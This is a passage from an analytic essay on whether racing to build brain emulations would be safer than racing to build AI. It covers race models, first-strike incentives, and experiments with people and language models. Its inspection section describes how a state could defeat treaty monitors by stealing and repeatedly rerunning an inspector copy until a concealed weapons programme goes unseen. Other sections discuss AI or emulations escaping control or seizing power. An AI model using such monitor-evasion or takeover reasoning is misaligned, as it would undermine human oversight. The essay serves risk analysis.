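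Fear of losing also affects when states start to use a technology. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) argues that intense security competition can lead states to deploy a new technology during its dangerous "break-in period". For an emulation, this period would be the months or years of testing needed to find out how a copy changes as it learns.

### When it matters whose copy fails

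So far, we have assumed that a failure is equally bad for every team, whoever caused it. But the milder failures that people hope for from emulation might be worse for some teams than for others. If an emulation of a general seized power, the general's compatriots would live under a tyrant who spoke their language and perhaps wished their country well, while people in neighbouring countries would live under the same tyrant without those advantages.

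The following calculation extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues and does not come from their paper. Let a state's own failure cost it k, and a rival's failure cost it k + g. A tiny cut in safety, ε, still raises a state's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is now worth e if the winning project succeeds and g if it fails, or se + (1 − s)g on average. The cost of the cut is still εk/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives:

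s = (μk/n − g)/(e − g)

This holds when g is smaller than e, and s is zero if the formula gives a negative number.

With two states, μ = 0.8, k = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 when g is zero. It falls to 0.25 at g = 0.1 and to zero at g = 0.2, where failure is certain. The expected loss, averaged over domestic and foreign failures, rises from 0.30 to 0.41 and then to 0.60.

A fairly small preference has such a large effect because it removes a restraint on cutting safety in the original model, where winning is worth less as projects become more dangerous. If a state would rather suffer its own failure than a rival's, it still gains by winning when every project is sure to fail. At g = 0.2, this gain alone is enough to make the last cut in safety worthwhile.

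The same preference reduces safety less when failure is severe. At k = 1, a g of 0.2 lowers the safety level only from 0.8 to 0.67. But a disaster that bad would probably kill people in every country, in which case g would be close to zero anyway.

If failures mostly harm the state that causes them, g is negative and the effect reverses. Suppose a state loses 0.5 from its own failure and only 0.3 from a rival's. The safety level is then 0.57, compared with 0.4 when it loses 0.5 in both cases.

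Nobody has measured g, and its sign would depend on how the project failed. It would be negative if a deranged copy wrecked its own laboratory, and roughly zero if an inhuman mind threatened everyone. A positive g would most likely come from a power-hungry copy that is still attached to its own country. That failure seems less terrible to the country that caused it because the copy still has human motives.

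### Fear of a decisive advantage

States might also fight over a project before it finished. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

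According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the technology, if it could keep the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could still win the race. If the rivals didn't understand the technology, there would be no race to win. Secrecy is unlikely for such a large project. Rivals that still hope to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time for safety. Better protection against spies doesn't remove the danger either, because a rival that can no longer catch up by stealing the technology has a stronger reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

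Rendall and colleagues are less certain that governments would go this far. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war over research that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to destroy the program. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

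At first, the reasons for doubt are stronger for emulation. Brain scanning looks like medical research, and few governments have thought about the military uses of a copied mind. That could change quickly once a copy worked. Rivals might be able to use a state's electricity consumption to estimate how many copies it was running, but not how fast the copies ran or what they had learned. Both sides could then overestimate their chances in a war, which Rendall and colleagues fear could also happen with AI.

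Human motives do little to prevent this kind of war, because the attacker fears that the project will succeed. A milder failure could even make it harder for states to agree not to race. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same.

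Suppose that emulation makes racing less dangerous, so that racing alone is worth 6 and racing together is worth 3. A state then needs to be at least 43% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would race even if it knew the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman's hope for cooperation depends on racing being very dangerous, but emulation is attractive because it might make racing less dangerous.

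### Would a lead in emulation be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the winner of an AI race would dominate the losers. A lead of one generation might not be enough, though a lead of many might be. A large lead could be hard to get, because rivals can catch up by copying a leading system's outputs or stealing the system itself. People generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five would stop the best-equipped state attackers. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb a project that got too far ahead. And if AI improved very quickly, its makers might lose control of it, so that no state would have the advantage.

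Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider these points conclusive, but they illustrate their effect with simple payoffs. On the view they criticise, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. Because of their doubts about a decisive advantage, they also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint.

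Even with these payoffs, a state that is unsure what its rival will do has a reason to race, because racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rival's choice isn't fixed, since one state's racing may persuade the other to race. They add that extinction may be worse than domination by an adversary, which would make the case against racing stronger than their numbers suggest. The argument from extinction would be weaker for emulation if emulation failures rarely caused extinction.

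The two-state model by Roussel and colleagues can include doubts about whether a lead would be decisive. In the model, the winner's advantage, W, corresponds to enmity. With the values used earlier, two equally capable states can both pause if W is at most about 0.39 when k = 1, or 0.19 when k = 0.5. Suppose that W is 1 if a lead turns out to be decisive and 0.1 if it doesn't. A mutual pause is then stable if the states put the chance of a decisive lead below about 32% at k = 1, or below about 10% at k = 0.5. If emulation makes failure milder, states therefore need to be much more doubtful that a lead would be decisive before they will hold back.

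They might have good reason to be. Katzke and Futerman say that a decisive military advantage requires a very sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. The first emulations would have ordinary human intelligence. A state with enough computers to run a hundred of them would gain a hundred skilled workers. To gain a hundred million, it would need a huge stock of suitable computers when scanning first worked. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Even a very large workforce of emulated engineers would need time to design weapons that could find submarines or stop missiles, and factories would need time to build them.

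Katzke and Futerman also argue that an AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage would probably have improved very fast, which would make it harder to control. Copying a trusted person need not change that person's motives, so a state could add copies quickly without making them harder to control. But the problem would return if the state edited the copies to make them more intelligent.

This complicates the argument from human motives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate, partly because it might lose control of its AI. If emulations are more trustworthy, that reason is weaker, so a state would have more to gain by winning and its rivals would have more to fear.

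### Stolen processors and stolen people

Emulations run on computers, which can be hacked. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that much of the risk depends on whether computer security favours attackers or defenders. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing power, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily take it.

Stolen processing power matters more in a world of emulations because it can be used directly to run more people. In *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (Open Philanthropy, 2015), an interview summary, Eckersley says that a billionaire today who leads badly will probably fail to build a successful organisation. But an emulation could make more copies of itself, all working towards the same goal, so a thousand times the resources could mean a thousand times the capacity.

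If one of two states with equal numbers of processors stole a third of the other's, it could run twice as many emulations as its victim. Some of the new copies could be hackers, who would then steal more. Eckersley also warns that groups of emulations with reason to fear each other may have an incentive to attack first, and that such attacks could escalate unexpectedly. A state would be under pressure to attack first if it expected to lose its computers in the first hour of a conflict.

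Thieves could also take the emulations themselves. This could let a lagging state catch up, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect with AI. But while a stolen language model will generally work for whoever runs it, a stolen copy of a patriotic engineer might refuse. This loyalty would delay the thief more than it would protect the owner, because the thief could hide the theft, pretend to be the engineer's own government, and restart the copy with a new story each time it became suspicious. Once a story worked, the thief could save that copy and duplicate it.

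Whether researchers should share their work also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think open development would make emulation safer if the computers running emulations could be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they could not. They tentatively favour open scientific methods and open-source software because they see some reasons to think security is achievable. Openness should reduce any one state's advantage, and so the fear of losing. But if attack is much easier than defence, openness would also give more states the means to start a conflict that rewards whoever strikes first.

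### A first strike that copies could survive

Shulman uses a hypothetical war to show how copying could weaken deterrence. Superorganisms live in one country, and individuals who care about their own survival live in the other. Either country could completely destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For the individuals, a 90% chance of death is a powerful reason not to attack. Shulman argues that for the superorganisms, these losses would be no worse than everyday deletion and replacement. They could soon build new computers from "the spoils of war" and run new copies on them.

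If this is right, mutual deterrence would fail because one side would no longer mind retaliation. However, the example assumes that the attacker can replace its computers as easily as its people. A saved copy in a bunker might survive, but the people in this country live on its computers, so retaliation that killed 90% of them would probably destroy most of the hardware too. It might also hit the power stations and chip factories needed to replace that hardware. The attacker could make little use of the enemy's industry because its own first strike would have destroyed it.

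The attacker would need about 3.3 doublings to grow back from a tenth of its former size. Shulman suggests that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. If it doubled every two weeks, the attacker would recover in about seven weeks. If it doubled once a year, recovery would take more than three years, and if no chip factory survived, growth might not start at all. A third country that had been half as strong as the attacker would initially be five times as strong. The strike therefore makes sense only if the attacker would recover very quickly or has no other rival to fear.

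Copying would also make the victim harder to destroy. A country that kept saved copies and spare computers in several friendly states might lose all its territory and still recover. It could also aim its own weapons at whatever the superorganism valued. Members who did not mind being deleted might still care a great deal about losing the factories and archives they needed to pursue their shared aims.

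Shulman's basic point holds despite these objections. A government whose soldiers and officials do not fear death will accept risks that a human government would refuse, as long as it expects enough of its assets to survive. This is another case of risk compensation, except that the danger is war instead of a failed project, and the humans in both countries would have no backups.

### Inspectors who forget

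States could reduce these dangers by agreeing to limits and checking that everyone kept to them. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors either see too little to detect cheating or see so much that they may learn things that would help their own side in a war. Treaties have better prospects when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and isn't used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman believe this is true of superintelligence projects, which at present would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

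Inspectors might be able to monitor emulation before the first success, because a plant that could image a whole human brain slice by slice would need a great many specialised microscopes. Once emulations existed, though, a computer running an emulated weapons designer would look much like one running an emulated accountant. If emulations did much of a country's work, inspectors would need access to nearly everything, including the armed forces.

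Shulman proposes that emulations could do this inspection themselves. Suppose two countries distrust each other, and each has a government staffed by copies of one trusted person. Joint teams of copies from both governments would monitor each country for violations of a treaty against dangerous technology. The teams would regularly revert to an earlier saved version, so they would forget any military secrets they had seen. Each country could then let the other's inspectors in without helping them plan an attack.

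The scheme has demanding requirements. The teams would run inside open-source software designed to protect them from tampering, and their members would examine the incoming data together. Each member would need an independent way to alert the outside world. All messages would have to be public and too short to hide a code in. The teams would also observe and test everyone in the world.

The scheme depends on computer security, which also worried Eckersley and Sandberg. A host country that stole a copy of an inspector could run it thousands of times in private, trying different ways of hiding a weapons program until it found one the inspector missed. Resetting inspectors would make this easier, because the real inspector would arrive in almost the same state as the stolen one. Replacing inspectors often would make it harder, but each government would then have to test the loyalty of the new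 ones each time.

Shulman suggests that more states could join until the arrangement amounted to a single world power. That might end the race, but it would also give a few saved minds authority over everyone, which risks lasting tyranny. States racing to build the first emulation could not use the scheme anyway, because the inspectors would have to be emulations.

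## Would a leader with emulations use its lead for safety?

The first team to build an emulation would have some time before its rivals caught up. Salamon argues, in joint work with Shulman, that fast computers could make this time much longer for the emulations. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before any other country. If the first team had a similar lead and could run its emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would experience those four years as four thousand. They could spend that time designing safety measures for more powerful AI instead of rushing to stay ahead.

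A leader with emulations could use its lead for safety only if the computers were fast enough, the lead lasted, and whoever controlled the emulations chose careful work over other uses of the lead. The atomic bomb is a somewhat discouraging precedent, because Soviet spies helped end the American lead and the United States used part of that lead to build more bombs.

Four thousand years of thinking would also produce much less than four thousand years of research, because chemical reactions, construction work and training an AI on the same computers would take as long as before. Suppose a tenth of a research programme is spent waiting for these. Work that takes human researchers 100 years would then take the emulations 10 years of waiting and about five weeks of thinking. In a four-year lead, they would complete about 40 years' worth of research.

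The copies' loyalty would also have to survive all that time, since resetting them to prevent value drift would erase what they had learned.

### How fast could an emulation run?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation could run at no more than about five times human speed with current technology. A four-year lead would then give the emulations at most 20 years of thinking time. If a tenth of a human researcher's time goes to waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, the emulations would complete about 14 years' worth of human research.

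The estimate uses a fairly detailed model of the brain's 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The simplest program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second. That would take between 400,000 and a million Nvidia H100s, which are chips for AI data centres. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nearly all of these updates would change nothing. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it.

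This would save a lot of calculation but much less memory, because the computer must store the state of every synapse between signals. The essay estimates that storing these states would take 1 million to 3.5 million gigabytes, depending on how many weak synapses engineers could safely leave out. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of them, or other chips with the same total memory. At $2 per chip per hour, the middle estimate of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

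The need to keep all these chips in step limits the speed. The program simulates the whole brain in steps of 100 microseconds, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. At human speed, the chips have the full 100 microseconds to complete each step. At five times human speed they have 20, and calculating how the neurons change takes about 11 of those, leaving nine for passing signals between chips. At ten times human speed they have only 10, which is too short even for the calculation. At a thousand times, they would have to finish each step in a tenth of a microsecond, during which light travels 30 metres.

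Adding chips would make an emulation faster, up to a point, because each chip would handle fewer neurons. A rich state might therefore run a few emulations somewhat faster than the essay suggests. But at a hundred times human speed, a simulation step would last about as long as a message takes to cross the network and back, and extra chips would not make messages travel faster.

Running one emulation throughout a four-year lead would cost about $1.4 billion. The essay uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, and 1% of those could run about 50 emulations. Even at five times human speed, an hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. A leader that only wanted more safety research could get far more of it by hiring people. The advantage of emulations would be that one mind could do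 20 years of work on a problem during the four-year lead.

These figures are rough. The author says the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendices, which contain the chip calculation. Nobody has published a test of how quickly so many chips could exchange signals between simulated neurons, and the essay allows that delays could make this exchange two to five times slower. The largest simulation it mentions, from 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of human speed. At that speed, an emulation would experience a four-year lead as about 12 days.

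The estimate could also be too pessimistic. The essay cites a calculation that the brain's useful work might need only about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed simulation needs. Engineers might achieve some of this reduction by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. The author thinks such a network could imitate the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but is much less confident that it would stay faithful for the months or years that a long safety project would require.

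Better chips would help too, and Salamon assumes that fast hardware is plentiful when the first emulation works. This is hard to reconcile with Eckersley and Sandberg's case for developing emulation early, before computers become fast. Slow computers would give everyone else time to adjust, but the leader would gain only a few extra years of thought, rather than the centuries that fast computers could provide. Fast computers would also make the change much more sudden for the leader's rivals.

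### What a long lead does to the race before it

Losing the race is worse when the lead is more valuable. If one state's emulations could do centuries of work before a rival had any emulations, they could design weapons as well as safety measures, and the rival might be unable to tell which they were designing.

In the basic race model, a leader takes every precaution if its lead is large enough and everyone knows how large it is. But before the race, no team knows that it will be the leader, and the prospect of facing a rival with such an advantage raises every team's enmity.

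A simple extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how the two effects compare. Two teams race to build the first emulation, neither knows how capable either team is, and μ is 0.8. A failure is as bad as in the original model. The winner later faces another danger, such as developing advanced AI, where a failure would be just as disastrous. If this danger is the same whichever team wins, it reduces the value of every successful outcome by the same proportion, so it does not change how careful the teams are in the race.

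With an enmity of 0.5, the first emulation succeeds 80% of the time. If the later danger is 50%, the chance of surviving both stages is 40%. If emulations are very fast, and losing to a team that has them is as bad as a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and the first emulation succeeds only 40% of the time. To keep the chance of surviving both stages at 40%, the winner would have to use its long lead to remove the later danger completely.

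The result is better if the later danger was already very high. If that danger is 80%, the chance of surviving both stages with an enmity of 0.5 is only 16%. If the long lead cuts the later danger to 40%, the overall chance rises to 24%, even though the race is more reckless. The lead-time argument is therefore most convincing to people who expect the next technology to go badly without a long lead.

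If emulations ran at only five times human speed, losing the race would be less frightening, but the winner would also have less time for safety work. A team could reassure its rivals and reduce enmity by agreeing in advance to share its emulations with them, but sharing would give up its lead.

### How people behave in a laboratory race

Even a team with a long and secure lead might not use it carefully. Emulations might take the long view, as Salamon suggests, but the government or company that owned the computers would probably make the decision, and its leaders would be ordinary people. They would also be paying $40,000 an hour for each emulation and might want something more immediate in return.

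*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence about how people behave while they are still racing. The researchers recruited 471 people online and had each run an imaginary company competing with another participant's. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied.

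At the end of the race, only a player who had won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows how often players chose Unsafe after the first round and how many points each player could expect from a nine-round race in which both always chose Unsafe. Two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each.

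| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Expected points if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 |

At the lowest risk, two unsafe players did slightly better than two safe ones, so choosing Unsafe was hardly reckless. At the highest risk, players who both always chose Unsafe lost nearly all of their winnings, yet people still chose it more than half the time. The temptation was strong because a single unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize against an opponent who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race at the highest risk, that move raised a player's expected winnings from 59 points to about 99.

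People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. The two groups differed by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is negligible. The 10% group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, other personal characteristics and the repeated choices within each pair.

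People facing a smaller danger took at most slightly more risk, so risk compensation came nowhere near cancelling the benefit. Multiplying the maximum risk by the share of unsafe choices gives an average setback risk of about 51% in the 90% group, 33% in the 60% group and 6% in the 10% group. This supports the hope that a safer technology would do less harm even in a race. However, the experiment varied how likely a setback was and kept its severity the same, whereas the main hope for emulation is that failures would be less severe.

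### Does being ahead make people careful?

The finding about falling behind comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 26% lower for each step they were ahead. Players who were behind were correspondingly more likely to choose Unsafe. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move.

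Players who were leading after a safe move tended to stay careful, but this pattern tended to reverse after an unsafe one. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead than if they were behind. If the same is true of emulation projects, how a team gained its lead may matter as much as the size of the lead.

The opponent's behaviour seemed to matter more than position. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allows for this, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and is just short of statistical significance.

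A leader that sees a rival take risks may therefore feel pressure to respond, despite its lead. The experiment can't establish this firmly, because each choice depended on everything that happened earlier in the race.

### People and language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and compared them with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, the humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often, while the three Gemini models chose it more often (73% to 83%).

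The humans differed from each other far more than the averages suggest. A program that grouped similar sequences of moves found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the humans. Every game by Claude Opus 5 and 93% of those by Claude Sonnet 5 fell into just two patterns, each beginning with both players choosing Safe.

This comparison is a poor guide to whether emulations would be more careful than AI, because a language model's caution in this game depends heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues also gave some of the models a description of their company's chief executive. Changing the description from a very cautious executive to one very fond of risk raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

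It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The human players had to pass a comprehension test, but the detailed check of the models covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

The models' uniformity may still be relevant to emulations, because each model played against another instance of itself, much as copies of one person might. Claude Opus 5, on both sides of the race, chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The result of a race between two copies of the same person would depend on who that person was, so the average behaviour of 340 different people would be a poor guide.

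This makes choosing whom to copy especially important, but the experiment suggests that choosing well would be difficult. Before the race, the human players chose among gambles that ranged from a certain payment to a very uncertain one. Pham and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.015) between this choice and how often the same people later chose Unsafe. Candidates' general attitude to gambling would therefore be very little help to a project looking for a careful leader. The project would have to observe them under competition, preferably against a reckless opponent.

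A race may also favor teams that are less likely to use a lead for safety. The human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than the losers. This is partly because of the rules, since both players started level and only unsafe moves gained ground. In a real race, a more skilled team could win while taking more precautions than its rivals. But when teams are about equally skilled, the leader is likely to be the team that took more risks. For the lead-time argument to hold, that team would have to become patient as soon as it got ahead.

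### From a game to an emulation project

The stakes in both studies were very small. The human players received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5, and the prize for winning the race was worth £2. People might be much more careful with a technology that could kill them, and they might be much more determined to win if losing meant living under a hostile power.

The risk in the game was private, whereas a failed emulation project could harm everyone. In Tan's model, private losses restrain players more than shared ones do, which implies that people would have been even more reckless if the risk had been shared. But someone willing to gamble with their own £2 might refuse to gamble with other people's lives, and neither study tested this.

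The players were also anonymous strangers who could not talk, make agreements or inspect each other's work. The game ended as soon as somebody won, so nobody ever had a secure lead to use. A closer test would continue after the first success. The winner could use its lead to work on safety or to increase its advantage while the loser slowly caught up, and a failure would harm both players. If faithful emulations ever existed, researchers could run that test on the same person many times, starting from the same saved state and changing only the length of the lead.

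## Does the danger return in a later race to artificial intelligence?

Emulation might only postpone the race to AI. Copies of an AI researcher could continue the research, and their owner could run as many as the available computers allowed. De novo AI would also still be worth pursuing, because engineers who build a mind from scratch don't have to fit it inside a skull or run it on energy from food. Eth therefore thinks emulation would probably lead to de novo AI, which would be more powerful. A team that lost the race to emulation would have a further reason to pursue AI, because it might be the only way to overtake the winner.

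In this later race, the mind that escaped control would not be human, so human motives would not make a failure milder. The severity of failure, k, would return to 1.

### Counting both transitions

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the arrival of emulation and the later arrival of AI as separate transitions, each with its own danger. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but is unsure whether emulation still helps when the danger of the second is included.

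Some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and that emulation carries a 10% risk. If emulation comes first, the world has a 90% chance of getting as far as AI, where it faces a further risk, r. The total risk is:

0.1 + 0.9r

If emulations did nothing to make AI safer, r would still be 30% and the total risk would be 37%. Developing emulations first is safer than going straight to AI only if r is below about 22%, which means emulations have to remove more than a quarter of the later danger. In the table, the risk from emulation stays at 10% and the risk of going straight to AI varies.

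| Risk of going straight to AI | Later AI risk at which emulation first breaks even | Share of the AI risk that emulations must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 63% |
| 30% | 22% | 26% |
| 60% | 56% | 7% |

This fits one of the conditions *Superintelligence 27* lists. Promoting emulation looks better to people who doubt that humans could solve the control problem (how to keep a very capable AI doing what its makers want).

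Adding the two risks treats a failed emulation and a failed AI as equally severe. Suppose instead that a failed emulation destroys only a fraction k of what is at stake, and that the rest is still exposed to the risk from AI. The break-even value of r is then (0.3 − 0.1k)/(1 − 0.1k). At k = 0.4 it is about 27%, which is much easier to achieve than 22%. But risk compensation could undo this improvement: if racers accepted a 25% chance of a failed emulation instead of 10% because failure was milder, the break-even value would fall back to 22%.

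### Would emulations make AI safer?

Bostrom has several reasons for expecting the second transition to go better. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would not overtake them as suddenly as it would overtake us. They might also find it easier to control an AI whose abilities were closer to their own. If they were more intelligent than humans, they would be better at the technical work. And the team that developed emulation first might have a long enough lead to develop AI without much interference. Eth makes a similar case, based mainly on the emulations' higher intelligence and speed.

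Most of these advantages come from emulations being more capable than people. Their human motives are a reason to trust them with the job, but don't make it easier. If the world could run only a few dozen emulations, at about five times human speed, a powerful AI would outpace them almost as easily as it would outpace ordinary researchers. Making them more intelligent would require editing them, which could change their values.

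A slower transition gives people more time to respond, but according to *Superintelligence 27* it also makes several powers more likely to share the new technology, which Bostrom considers bad. The basic race model shows why. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.8, two teams racing to build AI have a 20% chance of failure, just low enough for pursuing emulation first to break even in the 30% example. With three teams the chance is 47%, and enmity would have to fall to about 0.34 to bring it back down to 22%.

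Bostrom also thinks promoting emulation makes more sense if emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, presumably because extra funding could then change which comes first. He adds that promoting emulation suits people who want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late, and who worry less than he does about a second transition and neuromorphic AI.

### Spillover into brain-inspired AI

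Bostrom considers neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, AI the most dangerous route to human-level AI. Eth explains that it would lack an emulation's compassion and would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to align with chosen values. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicts that work on emulation would produce a distorted, roughly human mind before a faithful one, and would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before producing either.

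The Effective Altruism Forum essay against emulation research objects to the partial emulations that would come before a complete one, though a faithful emulation, in its view, might well be able to protect humanity from dangerous AI. Some of the brain's cells, circuits and chemical signals are far easier to study than others, so researchers will learn to reproduce parts of it long before they can reproduce the whole. These partial emulations could be as small as an accurate long-term model of one neuron. AI developers are better placed than anyone to turn such discoveries into more capable systems, and they don't need the parts of the brain that make people humane. The essay concludes that research solving between 5% and 95% of the problem of emulating a brain does harm, and that most programmes that make progress will end up in that range.

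The author considers several ways around this. A single secret project could develop a human emulation on its own, but it would have to keep an enormous research effort from leaking for many years. A project could try to copy a brain without understanding any of it, but in practice it would need to test models of neurons and small circuits along the way. It could also leave out the slow changes by which brains learn, but the resulting mind could not form new memories or ideas, and the author thinks it would be about as useful as current language models.

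People who favour emulation research often count spillover as a benefit. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes brain models as a tool for finding nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Schons led the project behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons began it hoping that copying human thought into AI would make AI safer, but is now less certain because AI is developing so quickly.

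A start-up called Flourish has raised $500 million to study real neurons and build AI that needs far less power than today's systems, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). The company doesn't need to emulate anyone's brain to succeed. Its existence supports the essay's claim that somebody would use the discoveries, but it also means that brain-inspired AI has backers whether or not anyone funds emulation.

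Whether an emulation programme reduces the overall risk depends heavily on how often failed programmes lead to neuromorphic AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary AI carries a 30% risk, neuromorphic AI carries 40%, and emulation followed by AI carries 23.5% in total (10% for emulation, then 15% for the later AI). If every failed programme led to neuromorphic AI, a programme would need at least a 61% chance of producing an emulation first to reduce the overall risk. If only a fifth of failed programmes did, and the rest left the risk at 30%, a 24% chance would be enough.

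Some kinds of emulation research may spill over into neuromorphic AI less than others. A wiring diagram shows how neurons connect but not how they learn, so the essay's author is slightly inclined to think that mapping brains is helpful on balance. Eth argues for nanoscale probes, which would record activity inside living neurons. Much of the brain's processing happens at that scale, so Eth thinks that emulation is unlikely without such probes and that developing them would favour emulation over neuromorphic AI. The essay's argument suggests the opposite, because a tool that reveals how neurons compute would be just as useful to a company like Flourish.

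Even without a theory to explain them, brain recordings could help AI developers, who can train a network to imitate them. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford University researchers plan to do something similar for scientific purposes, training an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The scans are too coarse to show individual neurons, so this "digital twin" would not be an emulation.

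### A day's acceleration, or much more?

The 2026 assessment that put the cost of running an emulation at $40,000 an hour also estimates that the spillover from investing $100 million in emulation before human-level AI arrives would make that AI arrive only about a day sooner.

The estimate multiplies neuroscience's share of the credit for progress in AI by the investment's share of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The author thinks the first share might be 20% over the whole history of AI, on a generous count, but about 5% over the past 15 years and close to nothing over the past five. Allowing for some chance of a larger contribution, the author settles on 3%. The author puts the second share at 7%. The result is 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. More cautious and more generous assumptions give a range from 0.2 to four days.

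The essay's author agrees that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. On that view, the past is a poor guide to what would happen if a project came close to success. The assessment does consider a sudden breakthrough, supposing a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and so speeds up AI by five years. This would raise neuroscience's share from 3% to 10%. With the same 7% of spending, the acceleration would be about 2.6 days. But this assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to yield the idea than one spent on other relevant neuroscience. If it were ten times as likely, because emulation researchers have to work out how neurons learn, the acceleration would be nearly four weeks.

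The two authors also have projects of different sizes in mind. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, emulating an insect-sized brain would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A $100 million investment would therefore fall far short of a human emulation, and probably below the range where the essay places most of the harm. If the acceleration grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would speed up AI by about 11 weeks, but the essay argues that the acceleration would grow faster than spending.

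Neither version of the estimate covers Bostrom's worry that spillover from emulation research might change what kind of AI arrives. If that research led developers to build a neuromorphic system instead of an ordinary one, the result could be more dangerous even if it arrived at the same time. So the assessment gives good reason to think that a modest investment would hardly affect the date of human-level AI, but it does not resolve the objection to a large programme, or to one that nearly succeeds.

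### Which technology is closer?

Spillover matters only if emulation research advances far enough to produce something worth taking. A second transition requires emulation to arrive before artificial intelligence, which on present evidence it probably won't.

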